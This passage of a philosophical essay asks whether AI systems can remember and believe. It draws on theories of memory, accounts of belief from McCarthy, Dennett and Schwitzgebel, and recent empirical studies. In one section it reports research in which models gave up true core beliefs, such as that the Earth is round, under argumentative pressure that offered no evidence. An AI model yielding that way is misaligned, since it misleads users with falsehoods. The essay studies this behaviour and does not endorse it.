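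After her stroke, Joan meets Debus's extra condition because she believes her story and would swear to it. Only the causal condition excludes her, and Debus doesn't propose dropping it.

Some philosophers have proposed adding a different requirement, that the person has a sense of having been there. Their test case is a real patient, RB, who could retrieve information from his past experiences but no longer felt that the memories were his. Michaelian and Robins suspect that both kinds of proposal confuse what makes something a memory with what makes it an episodic memory. If so, RB and the painter may both be remembering, but their memories lack something that episodic memory normally involves.

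### Remembering as reliable imagining

Michaelian goes further and drops the causal condition. A large body of research suggests that people use the same system to remember past events and to imagine future ones. It combines material from many experiences, and when someone pictures her next birthday, none of that material can have come from the birthday itself. Michaelian thinks that the same can be true when she pictures a past one. On his simulation theory, to remember is to "imagine the past in a reliable manner", where a reliable process is one that tends to produce mostly accurate representations. His argument goes roughly like this:

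1. Having a trace that contributes to one's account is not sufficient for remembering. If Joan's stroke had spared a trace of her aunt's dress, and she had made up everything else and been right by luck, she would still not remember the birthday.
2. So any theory needs a further condition, and the simplest is that the process be reliable.
3. A process can be reliable without using anything retained from the event, by working out what probably happened.
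4. So once we require reliability, we no longer need the causal condition.

Causal theorists can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth. A good historian can reliably reconstruct past events without remembering them, so a process's reliability doesn't show that it is remembering. They might also resist the first step by saying that Joan remembers only the dress.

Michaelian agrees that Joan doesn't remember her birthday in the original example, but for a different reason. Her damaged memory tends to produce false stories, and this one is true by luck. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* holds instead that such a story could be true and even justified, but doesn't count as remembering because of its causal history. We need to change the example to separate the two explanations.

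Suppose that Joan never had a stroke. She has retained nothing from her ninth birthday, but she has a good general idea of what the others were like, and she unknowingly uses this to form a vivid picture of the ninth. In her picture it rained, her brother was sick and her aunt brought a trifle. Each of these happened on eight out of ten of her birthdays, independently of the others. The chance that all three details are right for a given birthday is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, and the chance that at least two are right is about 90 per cent. If two out of three is accurate enough, the process is reliable, and Joan remembers her ninth birthday on the simulation theory but not on the causal theory.

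Causal theorists might reply that our memories could not be right so often unless past experiences caused them. Andonovski compares this to the case of a person who keeps winning the lottery, who must surely have some connection with the draw. But this only explains why memory is reliable in general. It doesn't settle Joan's case, because someone can win once by luck, and the event may not have caused a single accurate memory even if most memories are caused by the events remembered.

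Kent's case is more awkward for Michaelian, who excludes relearning by requiring that the person contribute some of the content. Kent doesn't do this while he is just repeating what Gray tells him. But Michaelian allows that someone who has relearned an event may later remember it, and Langland-Hassan reports that Michaelian has since come to think that remembering and relearning should not be distinguished at all. Anyone confident that Kent doesn't remember his accident will count this against the theory.

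Openshaw, in *(In defence of) preservationism and the previous awareness condition*, suggests that the two theories do not directly conflict, because the simulation theory describes a type of psychological process, while the causal theory is about what it takes to remember a particular thing. The healthy Joan illustrates this. She may be going through the same process as when she remembers her tenth birthday, from which she has retained a great deal, and notice no difference. But if her ninth birthday had been dry, she would still have said that it rained, just as Lewis's woman with the light meter would still have had her experience of a landscape if she had been in front of a harbour. Her niece, who wants to know about that particular day, learns nothing she couldn't have worked out from what the birthdays were usually like. The robot's owner would be in the same position if the robot had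 lost its note and said "in the hall drawer" because people often keep keys there.

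## Which parts of an AI system could hold memories

When the robot says "in the hall drawer" at three o'clock, its answer could have come from several places. The weights might have supplied it, because people often keep keys in hall drawers. In another robot, the morning's picture might still be in the context window. Or the software might have found a record in a database, perhaps a note the robot wrote at 9:04. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) surveys engineers' work on such stores and compares them by what goes in, how the system gets it back and how long it lasts. It cautions that borrowing terms from psychology is not evidence that any of these stores works like human memory.

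Each store passes Martin and Deutscher's test for memory if it lets the system represent an event that it observed, accurately enough, by drawing on a trace of that event.

### The weights

Only training normally changes the weights. They are part of what computes each token, and the model doesn't look things up in them, so using them is nothing like the student's feeling the marks on his palm. But it is less clear that the weights hold traces of particular events.

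Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, looked in networks' weights for physical memory traces, which neuroscientists call engrams. One of their networks sorts small pictures into ten classes, including cats. They wanted to isolate a part of the weights that reproduces the network's internal response to cats, does nothing when the network receives other pictures, gives an untrained network the ability to recognise cats, and takes that ability away when removed. They multiply each layer's weights by C/(C + R), where C and R are matrices. C measures the activity that cat pictures produce in the layer's input, and R measures the activity from all the other pictures. Roughly, if cats account for nine tenths of the activity along some direction, nine tenths of the weight acting on that direction goes into the cat engram. When the team subtracted the engram for one class, accuracy fell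 on that class and stayed fairly stable on the others.

This is good evidence that weights hold separable information about cats, but not that they hold a trace of any particular cat picture. The calculation uses the final weights and the network's response to cat pictures as a group, so it can't show which pictures changed the weights during training. The case of Joan's wet birthdays raised the same difficulty.

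Even a trace of a single document would not be a trace of the event the document describes. Suppose developers train a model on a newspaper report of a flood, and the model can later give the date and the height of the water. It has retained this from the report, but it didn't observe the flood, any more than we observed the Battle of Waterloo, so at best it remembers a fact. This holds even if the document is about the system itself. Suppose the robot breaks a vase, its owner complains about it online, and developers train the next version of the model on her complaint. The robot may then say "I once broke a vase," but it would be in the position of Kent, who learned about his own accident from Gray.

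Öhman (2025), in *Wherever there is AI there is memory*, regards trained models as the human past itself, synthesised from its digital traces and able to act in the present. He estimates that a person would need nearly 100,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-4. His account may be a good description of what a society preserves in its models, but it concerns other people's past rather than the model's own.

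A model's network processed the report during training. To remember reading it, though, the model would have to retain something about the occasion as well as the content, such as roughly when it happened or what came just before. Training a model to predict the words doesn't obviously require it to retain such details.

Some AI systems train on records of events in which they took part. Boyle and Blomkvist, in *Elements of Episodic Memory*, describe one that learned to play Atari video games by storing its past episodes and repeatedly training on random samples of them. But if its weights retain only a better way of playing, the system has procedural memory. To have episodic memory, it would also have to be able to represent a particular game it had played.

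### The context window

For each token in the context window, the model computes lists of numbers, which the software stores and attention uses when the model processes later tokens. These lists normally last only as long as the token stays in the window.

While the picture of the drawer is still in the window, the model draws on numbers it computed when it first processed the picture. Those numbers are states that an earlier encounter produced and that the system uses later, so they are reasonable candidates for traces. Calling this memory may seem odd, because the robot seems able to look at the picture again, as we can look again at a page on the desk. But we take the page in afresh each time, whereas the model reuses its earlier computation.

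An experiment on the order of events supports this. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of 50-word passages from Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* to 97 people who had finished the novel within the past 30 days, and asked which passage came first. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B answered the same kind of question with the whole novel in their context windows. On 296 pairs, both the people and the models did little better than chance when the passages were close together and improved as the distance grew. Both models got at least 70 per cent right for passages that were far apart.

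The models might have worked out the order from the plot or learned the novel in training. To check, the team shuffled the book in blocks of four sentences, so the correct answer was the order in which the model had received the blocks. That order could not be worked out from the plot or the published novel. Both models did about as well as before.

The researchers then looked for the mechanism in the models' attention heads, the units that select information from earlier tokens. In one head, the stored numbers had a component that changed steadily from the beginning of the text to the end, like a timestamp. When a passage reappeared in the question, this head retrieved the timestamp from the passage's first appearance. Removing this component while the model processed the question lowered accuracy by 10 to 15 per cent, to near chance. Strengthening it in the smaller model raised accuracy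 by up to 9 per cent.

The model's encounter with the text produced a state that held information about when each passage came, and the interventions showed that this state affected its answers. The shuffled books also tie the answers to this model's own encounter with the text, which bears on the requirement of having observed the event. But the event was only the arrival of some text, and unlike the human readers, the models still had the book in the context window. Both models are also from 2024, though the team found a similar head in two other models in smaller experiments.

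Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, compared 50 people with nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on ten memory tasks. The tasks included repeating digits, recalling a story and finding routes on a map studied earlier. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model could repeat lists of up to 20. Telling the models to imitate people with limited memories had little consistent effect. Making them answer from at most four stored notes brought their scores closer to the human ones, but they still made different kinds of mistakes from people. For example, many of their wrong answers left off the end of the list.

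These scores measure only performance. Someone who had secretly written the digits down could also repeat 20 of them, so we can't tell from the score alone whether the answer came from a memory trace or from notes. Rupert's objection to Clark suggests that remembering has to work as it does in people, and if so, the mistakes would matter more. But we would still say that a woman who never forgot a digit remembered the digits, so human patterns of forgetting don't seem to be part of what "remember" means.

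### Records in an external database

A database outside the model can hold manuals, emails, web pages and sensor logs, and keep them until somebody deletes them. If a robot finds a washing machine's manual there and tells its owner which button to press, it is reading about something it has not observed.

Han and colleagues also distinguish memory from plain retrieval, because a memory system has to determine what to store, when to update it and what to delete. The distinction is sensible for engineers, but it isn't a criterion for remembering. People remember many things they never decided to keep, and a librarian can decide which books to keep without remembering their contents.

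A database can also hold a system's own history. Boyle and Blomkvist describe Soar, an AI architecture that stores copies of its past states, including what it was sensing at the time, and later retrieves them from a partial match. These records do come from events the system observed. Whether the system is remembering when it draws on them depends on how it uses them, and the same is true of notes an agent writes for itself.

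### Notes an agent writes for itself

Last Tuesday the robot met Tomas, the owner's new lodger, and helped him carry his boxes upstairs. Tomas mentioned he was allergic to nuts. Afterwards the robot saved a note: "Met Tomas, new lodger. Allergic to nuts. Helped with boxes." The conversation is no longer in the context window. Today Tomas reaches for a slice of cake, the software retrieves the note, and the robot says, "Careful, that has nuts in it. Have you finished unpacking?"

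The robot was there on Tuesday, what it implies about the meeting is true, and the meeting caused the note that led to the remark. But the same was true of the student, who had read the chemistry book. Like him, the robot can report only what its record supplies, so if Tomas asks whether any of the boxes rattled, it can only guess.

The creatures with metal boxes couldn't report more than their boxes held either. Martin and Deutscher still allowed that these creatures remember, because they don't consult the box as the student consults his palm. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that a written record can work this way too. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. To see the same exhibition,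 he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. We say that Inga believed the museum was there even before she thought about it. According to Clark and Chalmers, we should say the same of Otto, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her.

In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark calls the most common objection "the Otto 2-step". According to this objection, Otto at first believes only that the address is in his notebook, and comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street only after looking it up. Clark and Chalmers reply that we could also say that Inga first believes her memory contains the address, then retrieves it, and then believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. We don't, because she simply uses her memory, and the extra belief would explain nothing. Otto uses his notebook just as habitually, so the extra belief is "one step too many" in his case too.

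This reply works only for records that someone relies on as Otto does. Clark requires that the record be reliably available and typically used, that it be easy to consult, and that the person accept its contents more or less automatically. He thinks searching the web on a phone fails because we don't trust the results in that way. One kind of AI agent is fairly close to Otto. Its software adds relevant notes to the context window before the model begins its answer, and the model uses them without checking them. In another kind, the model issues a search command, gets several notes back and checks whether they are out of date. The two-step description fits this second agent well, even if its notes are word for word the same as the first agent's.

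The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that the marks in a notebook have meaning only by convention, unlike states of the brain. Clark answers by imagining Martians whose brains store images of printed words and later interpret them. He thinks we would readily count the stored images as part of the Martians' minds. An agent that stores sentences and processes them again is similar to these Martians. That its notes are in English therefore doesn't seem a good reason to deny that it can remember with them.

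A stored record of a past event might give an AI system a belief about the event without enabling it to remember the event. Otto's notebook gives him a belief about where the museum is, but Clark and Chalmers don't argue that an entry about a past visit would enable him to remember the visit. He could be like the man who remembers that he visited the CN Tower, but only because his parents told him. Likewise, someone may read in his own childhood diary that he went to the zoo and still not recall the day. If he does recall it, the philosopher Christoph Hoerl argues, his ability to represent the day must rest on something besides the diary entry.

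If the robot uses its note as Otto uses his notebook, it seems right to say that it remembers that it met Tomas and that he is allergic to nuts, but not that it remembers meeting him. If it instead consults the note and weighs up what it says, it is reading about the meeting, as the student reads his palm. And if somebody had planted the note and the meeting had never happened, the robot would not remember a meeting, however smoothly it used the note.

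The robot would have a better claim to remember the meeting itself if it had kept more than a description of it. Suppose the software saved the numbers the model computed during the meeting and reloaded them today. The robot might then be able to say that one of the boxes rattled, although it had never put this into words. It would be using states that the meeting produced, much as the creatures use their metal boxes. Agents don't usually work like this. According to *REMem* (2026), even advanced memory systems for agents favour general knowledge over the details of particular interactions.

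| Store | Did the system observe the event? | Does it draw on a trace of the event? | What it could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No, for events described in training texts | Of the text, blended with many others | Memory of facts |
| Context window | Yes, for what arrived in this conversation | Yes, for the order of passages in two models | Short-lived memory of events |
| External database | Usually not | Usually not; the model reads a record | Information it has looked up |
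| The agent's own notes | Yes, if today's system is the one that was there | Only of what it put into the note | Memory of facts about its own past |

### What counts as a model's own experience

In the table, an event counts as observed if the system took it in through its camera or text input, or took part in it. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) draws a similar line, reserving episodic memory in AI for events that happen while a model is in use, as opposed to facts it merely acquires. It is still unclear whether today's instance shares a past with the instance that met Tomas, and whether taking in a picture amounts to experiencing anything.

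The psychologist Endel Tulving, who introduced the distinction between episodic and semantic memory, called remembering an episode "mental time travel" and thought it involved conscious awareness of the past. On his account, none of the four stores can give a model episodic memory unless the model is conscious. Animal researchers often use a weaker criterion. They found that scrub jays act as if they remember what food they hid, where and when, and this can be tested without knowing what the birds experience.

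Boyle and Blomkvist suggest the term "event memory" for systems that combine several details of a past event in one representation, perhaps without any sense that the event is past or that it happened to them. They note that AI researchers use "episodic memory" freely, while many researchers who study animals say only "episodic-like". This difference could give readers of both literatures the impression that the evidence for episodic memory is stronger in machines than in animals such as jays.

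## Belief as a pattern of behaviour

If the robot remembers that Tomas is allergic to nuts, it presumably also believes that he is, since it would be odd to say that it remembers his allergy but has no opinion about whether he has one. Belief covers more than memory, though, because the robot could also believe something false about Tomas. Philosophers disagree about whether having a belief depends on what happens inside the believer or only on how it acts and would act. Machines count as believers more easily on the second kind of view, and on its simplest form even very simple machines count.

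### McCarthy's thermostat

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, wrote that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand the machine, predict what it will do or repair it.

McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too hot. He ascribed to it the goal that the room should be OK and three possible beliefs, which are that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK. He did not ascribe to it beliefs about other subjects, such as who won the battle of Waterloo, or about its own beliefs. He admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs or goals to a thermostat to understand it, and that he was partly trying to provoke people.

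He did set standards for ascribing beliefs. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible, include some of their own obvious consequences and change sensibly as new information comes in. Together with the machine's goals, they should explain what it does. Anything the machine asserts should be among its beliefs unless we think it is lying. We should also ascribe as few beliefs as we can, which rules out ascribing any to a stone.

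Ascribing beliefs to a machine can help in finding faults. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. The actual cause was a stuck valve. He thought that even a programmer with a complete listing of a program might need to describe it in terms of beliefs, because she usually can't observe its current state, and simulating it could be a billion times too slow.

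The philosopher John Searle objected that the study of the mind starts from certain facts, including that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that any theory that implies otherwise is false. He added that if thermostats have beliefs, so do telephones and adding machines, and we can no longer distinguish things with minds from things without them.

McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that he didn't think all machines had beliefs. He thought we should ascribe beliefs to a system only when doing so is the best way to express what somebody knows about it. For example, we might tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. He compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1, which we include in the number system even though nobody would invent one just to deal with nothing and one thing.

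The candle example shows that the ascription can be useful, which Searle could accept. It is less clear that it is legitimate by McCarthy's own standard. If we learn that a woman believes the room is too hot, we can expect her to open a window, take off her jumper or complain, or perhaps to put up with the heat because her mother feels the cold. If we learn that the thermostat believes the room is too hot, we get much less information, because we can expect only that it will turn off the heating.

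### Fewer rival interpretations

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, defended interpretationism, the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict and make sense of its behaviour. To identify them, we treat the system as rational and work out what it ought to believe, given what it has had the chance to learn, and what it ought to want, given its needs. We then predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. Dennett held that a system really has beliefs if this method reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour, and that nothing more is required.

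For Dennett, correctly predicting an object's behaviour by ascribing beliefs to it is not enough to make it a believer. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett excluded the lectern because we already knew it would stay put and chose the beliefs to fit.

Another worry is that belief might depend on how clever the observer is. Dennett considered Martians who can predict everything we do from physics alone, without mentioning beliefs. He replied that they would miss a real pattern in our behaviour. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of his fingers and vocal cords, and the effect on the market will be the same. All these movements are ways of ordering the shares, but the Martians could see that only by interpreting him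 as having beliefs and desires.

Dennett pointed out that a thermostat's control mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in the mechanism makes its state a belief about temperature. But suppose we give the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is probably cold in December. We also let it buy its own fuel and check the windows for draughts. With each addition, it becomes harder to imagine the same device controlling a tank or a train. Eventually only one interpretation is workable in practice, and Dennett thought we could then say the device has beliefs about heat and the room it heats.

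McCarthy compared interpreting a machine to solving a cryptogram. If each letter stands for another, "XQZ" could mean "cat", "sun" or hundreds of other words, but a whole page of cipher almost never has two sensible solutions. Likewise, a robot that only printed "in the hall drawer" would give us very little evidence for choosing one interpretation over another. It is much harder to find a rival interpretation of a robot that goes to the drawer when its owner asks for her keys, looks elsewhere if the drawer is empty, and stops her at the door when she is leaving without them.

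This explains how a system's belief could be about one thing and not another, but Searle doubted that the system has beliefs at all. Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a stricter test that still considers only behaviour. Under his "unity condition", we can explain an animal's behaviour by its beliefs and desires only if they unify episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One stimulus and one response cover everything it does, so we don't need beliefs to explain it. Suppose another animal finds food in many different ways, prompted by various sights and smells. These episodes share only the fact that the animal does something likely to get it food, so it makes sense to say that it wants food and thinks its action will get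 it some.

The thermostat fails this test, because it too has one kind of stimulus and one kind of response. McCarthy would probably have found the test too strict. In *Comments on Dennett's "True Believers"* (1979), written about an earlier version of the paper, he complained that Dennett was already asking for too much, and compared this to starting the number system at 2. Since everyone agrees about what a thermostat does, it matters little who is right. The unity condition is more useful for a system like the household robot, where we can look for many different actions that make sense only as ways of dealing with the same fact.

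### Schwitzgebel's imagined believers

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel also thinks that belief doesn't depend on a system's deep inner workings. On his view, to believe something is to have a certain pattern of dispositions, which include thoughts and feelings as well as outward behaviour. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous tends to say so, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted when she sees them and to think less of a friend's taste for buying them. These dispositions hold only other things being equal, so she may say nothing to a friend who is proud of a new pair. Schwitzgebel compares belief to extraversion. Something in an extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but being an extravert is just being disposed to act, think and feel as extraverts do.

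Schwitzgebel's cases vary what is inside a system, what it does and what it experiences. In one, an alien monitoring our internet sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees. It recoils and exclaims in its own language. It would buy a pair only as a joke, and it would think less of anyone who wore them. It has all the experiences of a human who hates them, but its inner architecture is as different from ours as possible. Schwitzgebel expects most of us to say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous. If so, a humanlike architecture isn't necessary for belief. It isn't sufficient either, since a being built just like us but with none of the alien's dispositions wouldn't have the belief.

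Schwitzgebel also mentions a being made of solid balsa wood that would always act exactly like somebody who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. He uses it to show that if only outward behaviour matters, this being has the belief. The case gives us much less reason to accept that view than the alien does. He grants that the being is presumably physically impossible, and it is hard even to imagine how solid wood could keep track of a conversation. Somebody who finds it absurd that the wood believes anything may conclude that behaviour isn't enough for belief. On Schwitzgebel's own view, if the wood has no experiences, it is at best an in-between case of a believer.

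The Weather Watchers, invented by the philosopher Galen Strawson, are the reverse of the balsa-wood being. They have thoughts and feelings about the weather but can't move. Schwitzgebel thinks we are still willing to ascribe beliefs when something like paralysis excuses a lack of behaviour. If a Weather Watcher can believe that it is about to rain, outward behaviour isn't necessary for belief. A behaviourist might reply that a paralysed person would speak up if the paralysis lifted, so she has the disposition but can't exercise it. This reply is harder to apply to the Weather Watchers, because they were never able to move.

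Schwitzgebel also gives a practical argument for his view. Suppose one friend believes plaid dungarees are hideous, while another merely "schmelieves" it, meaning she has all the same dispositions but a different architecture. We would want a word for what they have in common, because we need to know it to avoid buying either of them the wrong birthday present. He suggests that "believe" already is that word, or should be.

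### Belief without experience

Schwitzgebel expects people to go on disagreeing for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious. He therefore defines belief*, which requires the right behaviour, and the right patterns of thought so far as they show up in behaviour, but not experience. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if:

1. it consistently says so when someone asks;
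2. it often says so, or says things that fit, when the fact is relevant to another question;
3. it rarely denies it, claims not to know or denies something that obviously follows from it;
4. it commonly draws the obvious conclusions from it when they matter to what it is about to say; and
5. all this stays fairly stable unless the model gets new evidence that Paris is not the capital.

These conditions are deliberately vague. Schwitzgebel recommends asking whether an ascription is good enough for the purpose at hand.

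His robot example is a nurse's assistant that fetches pills from a drawer. Somebody secretly moves the pills while the robot is away, and at pill time it goes to the old drawer. We would naturally explain this by saying it thinks the pills are still there. A sophisticated robot would also tell other people the pills were there and, on finding the drawer empty, ask whether somebody had moved them. It would then search or call for help rather than hold out an empty hand to the patient.

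Moving the pills is a good test because it separates where they are from where the robot takes them to be. A machine that followed a radio signal from the pill bottle would go straight to the new drawer, and we could explain its route by the signal alone.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel thought that language models generally didn't meet his conditions. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron and gave its atomic number as 27. It then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and correctly concluded that the answer was cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. But he thought the models were very stable on common knowledge, such as the capital of France. Later models may be more consistent.

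### Sixteen answers from one degree of belief

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, September 2026) systematically tested consistency in nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, using 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

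For each case, the researchers collected 16 outputs. Three were estimates of how likely something was, such as the patient having the disease, and one of these was a numerical probability. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a simple decision, such as whether to screen the patient. For four others, the researchers specified how probable the disease had to be to justify screening. For another four they offered a bet, and for the last four they said how much worse it would be to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one.

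If a model acts on a belief about the patient, a single degree of belief, *z*, between 0 and 1, should be enough to predict all 16 outputs. For the decisions, Smolin and Wilder used this formula, where *p* is the probability that the model says yes:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *β* × log(*z* / (1 − *z*))

The expressions in brackets are odds. A probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The researchers estimated *α* and *β* from the data for each decision. They required *β* to be positive, so that a model that is more confident of the disease is also more likely to say yes. Together, *α* and *β* determine the threshold, which is the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. A larger *β* means the model switches from no to yes more sharply around the threshold.

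Suppose that a bet pays 4 points if the patient has kidney disease and costs 1 point if not. The expected gain is 4*z* − (1 − *z*), or 5*z* − 1, so the model should accept if *z* is above 0.2. Imagine a model whose threshold really is 0.2 and whose *β* is 4, and suppose that its other answers suggest a *z* of 0.3 for this patient. With these numbers, the formula says to divide the odds for *z* by the odds for the threshold and raise the result to the power of *β*:

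- The odds for *z* are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.
- Dividing by the threshold's odds of 0.25 gives about 1.71.
- Raising this to the fourth power gives odds of about 8.6 to 1 that the model accepts, which is a probability of 90 per cent.

If *z* were 0.1, the probability would be only 4 per cent. With a *β* of 1, the two probabilities would be 63 and 31 per cent, so knowing the model's degree of belief would tell us much less about what it would do.

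Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on some of the cases and tested it on others. In the test cases, they estimated *z* from the model's three likelihood estimates and used it to predict the decisions, or the other way round. They scored the predictions by concordance. For a decision, this is how often the prediction gave a higher probability of yes to a case where the model said yes than to one where it said no. Guessing would score 0.5. The highly capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and the weaker ones much lower. Adding a second hidden number to the formula, or allowing more flexible curves, didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

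The researchers also checked whether a formula fitted to one kind of question would work for another. They fitted it to two of the three ways of presenting a decision, such as bets and error costs, and used it to predict the third. They did the same with the three domains. The predictions remained very accurate for the best models but became considerably worse for the weaker ones.

How a choice was presented also affected weaker models more. A model that maximises its expected score should treat a bet at 4 to 1 the same as an instruction to screen any patient whose risk is at least 20 per cent. Weaker models often needed more confidence to bet than to screen. The strongest model Smolin and Wilder examined showed little of this effect. They don't conclude that the weaker models have no beliefs, since caution about bets could be a kind of risk aversion, and a model may have degrees of belief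 without holding them as exact probabilities.

For the best models, the probability they gave when asked had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. If the robot is as consistent about keys as these models were about patients, its owner could learn a lot by asking how sure it is that her keys are in the drawer.

### What successful prediction leaves open

Interpretationists hold that having a belief just is being predictable in this way, so for them the best models have degrees of belief about these patients and players, at least while they are reading about them. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, adds that not every kind of predictability counts. Any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and desires, so the ascribed beliefs have to connect with actions as a rational agent's would. The formula includes a modest version of this requirement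 by making *β* positive.

This test still doesn't exclude some very simple programs. A kidney calculator could work out a patient's risk from age and a few other facts, and say yes whenever the risk is above the threshold for the decision. Its risk estimates would predict all 13 of its kidney decisions, which was not true of any of the nine models, but hardly anyone would say the calculator believes a patient is ill. Unlike the calculator, language models show the same consistency in a party game and in social science, and can follow new instructions in ordinary English. Dennett and Bennett asked for this kind of variety, so the tests across domains are better evidence of belief than a high score in any one domain. However, all the tasks were single decisions, and Smolin and Wilder say longer tasks are still to be studied.

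They accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that these are evidence of belief. Somebody who agrees with Schwitzgebel that experience is part of belief could say that the models have only belief*. Others think that a believer needs the right kind of inner workings, and that perfect behaviour without them would prove nothing. One example is Blockhead, an imagined machine that looks up all its replies in a gigantic table. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) therefore examine internal representations as well as dispositions to act in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that current methods of looking inside models are too fragile to answer such questions by themselves, and that researchers should ground those methods in behaviour.

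### Giving way under pressure

Schwitzgebel's last condition requires a belief* to be stable. Nobody argued with the models in Smolin and Wilder's main study, but Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models would hold on to some very secure beliefs under pressure. They studied core beliefs, which people tend to keep even when they can't answer an argument against them, because so many other beliefs depend on them. For example, someone who sees a clever proof that 1 equals 2 assumes that it contains a mistake she hasn't found, rather than doubting arithmetic.

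The team chose five candidates: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They argued with eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. They appealed to friendship and trust, told the models that they were only repeating their training data, exploited earlier concessions and criticised the way the models argued, but offered no evidence against any of the five facts. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or explicitly suspended judgement.

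Every model eventually gave up its original claim. The older ones typically did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were often enough. Some of the newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted those appeals but gave way to philosophical arguments. They conceded that their confidence only reflected their training, then that they couldn't independently check their own reasoning, and finally withdrew the claim. When they gave way, none took the option of keeping the belief while admitting they couldn't answer the argument.

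Sokol and colleagues tested only whether a model ever gave way, and they counted a single failure in five attempts as enough. They don't report how often models gave way, and they didn't put people through the same conversations. The models may also have been playing along. The team told them not to and excluded openly hypothetical answers, but a model could pretend without saying so. After agreeing that the Earth is flat, GPT-4o described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp, which could reflect a changed belief or just be a story. One way to find out would be to ask the model, later in the same conversation, for the shortest flight from Santiago to Sydney. If it still gave a route far south towards Antarctica, it would still be relying on a round Earth.

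These results are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's. A model could answer consistently about a patient in 16 separate conversations and still abandon its answer in one long argument. A belief also doesn't have to be a core belief. The robot's owner may believe her keys are in the drawer and change her mind as soon as her son says he moved them, and the robot should do the same. But suppose she tells the robot it can't really know anything about drawers, because it is only repeating a note. She has given it no evidence about the keys. If it then stops saying they are in the drawer and stops going there to fetch them, it fails Schwitzgebel's last condition. If it stops saying so but still goes to the drawer, it has only some of a believer's dispositions, and on his account it is an in-between case.

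## Belief as an inner state

Schwitzgebel's balsa-wood being is a poor test of whether behaviour is enough for belief, because nobody can explain how solid wood would hold a conversation. Blockhead, from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), is a better test because its mechanism is simple. The paper argues against the view that being intelligent means having the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. Block used "intelligent" to mean able to think or reason at all. He put the view in terms of capacity so that people who are paralysed, or who pretend to be stupid, would not be counterexamples.

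### Blockhead

Suppose that a huge team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side's remarks are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they imagine what one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. The machine then works like this:

1. The user types a sentence.
2. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with that sentence.
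3. It picks one of them at random and prints the next sentence in it.
4. The user replies, and the machine searches for conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can reply sensibly to anything for an hour. If it makes a clever pun, some programmer thought of that pun. Block compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We stop admiring the man for his brilliant moves when we learn that he is copying them.

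Block concluded that the capacity to reply sensibly isn't sufficient for intelligence, and that it matters how a system produces its replies. The same seems to hold for belief. Blockhead may print "Paris is the capital of France" whenever someone asks for the capital, but if it doesn't think at all, it doesn't believe that Paris is the capital.

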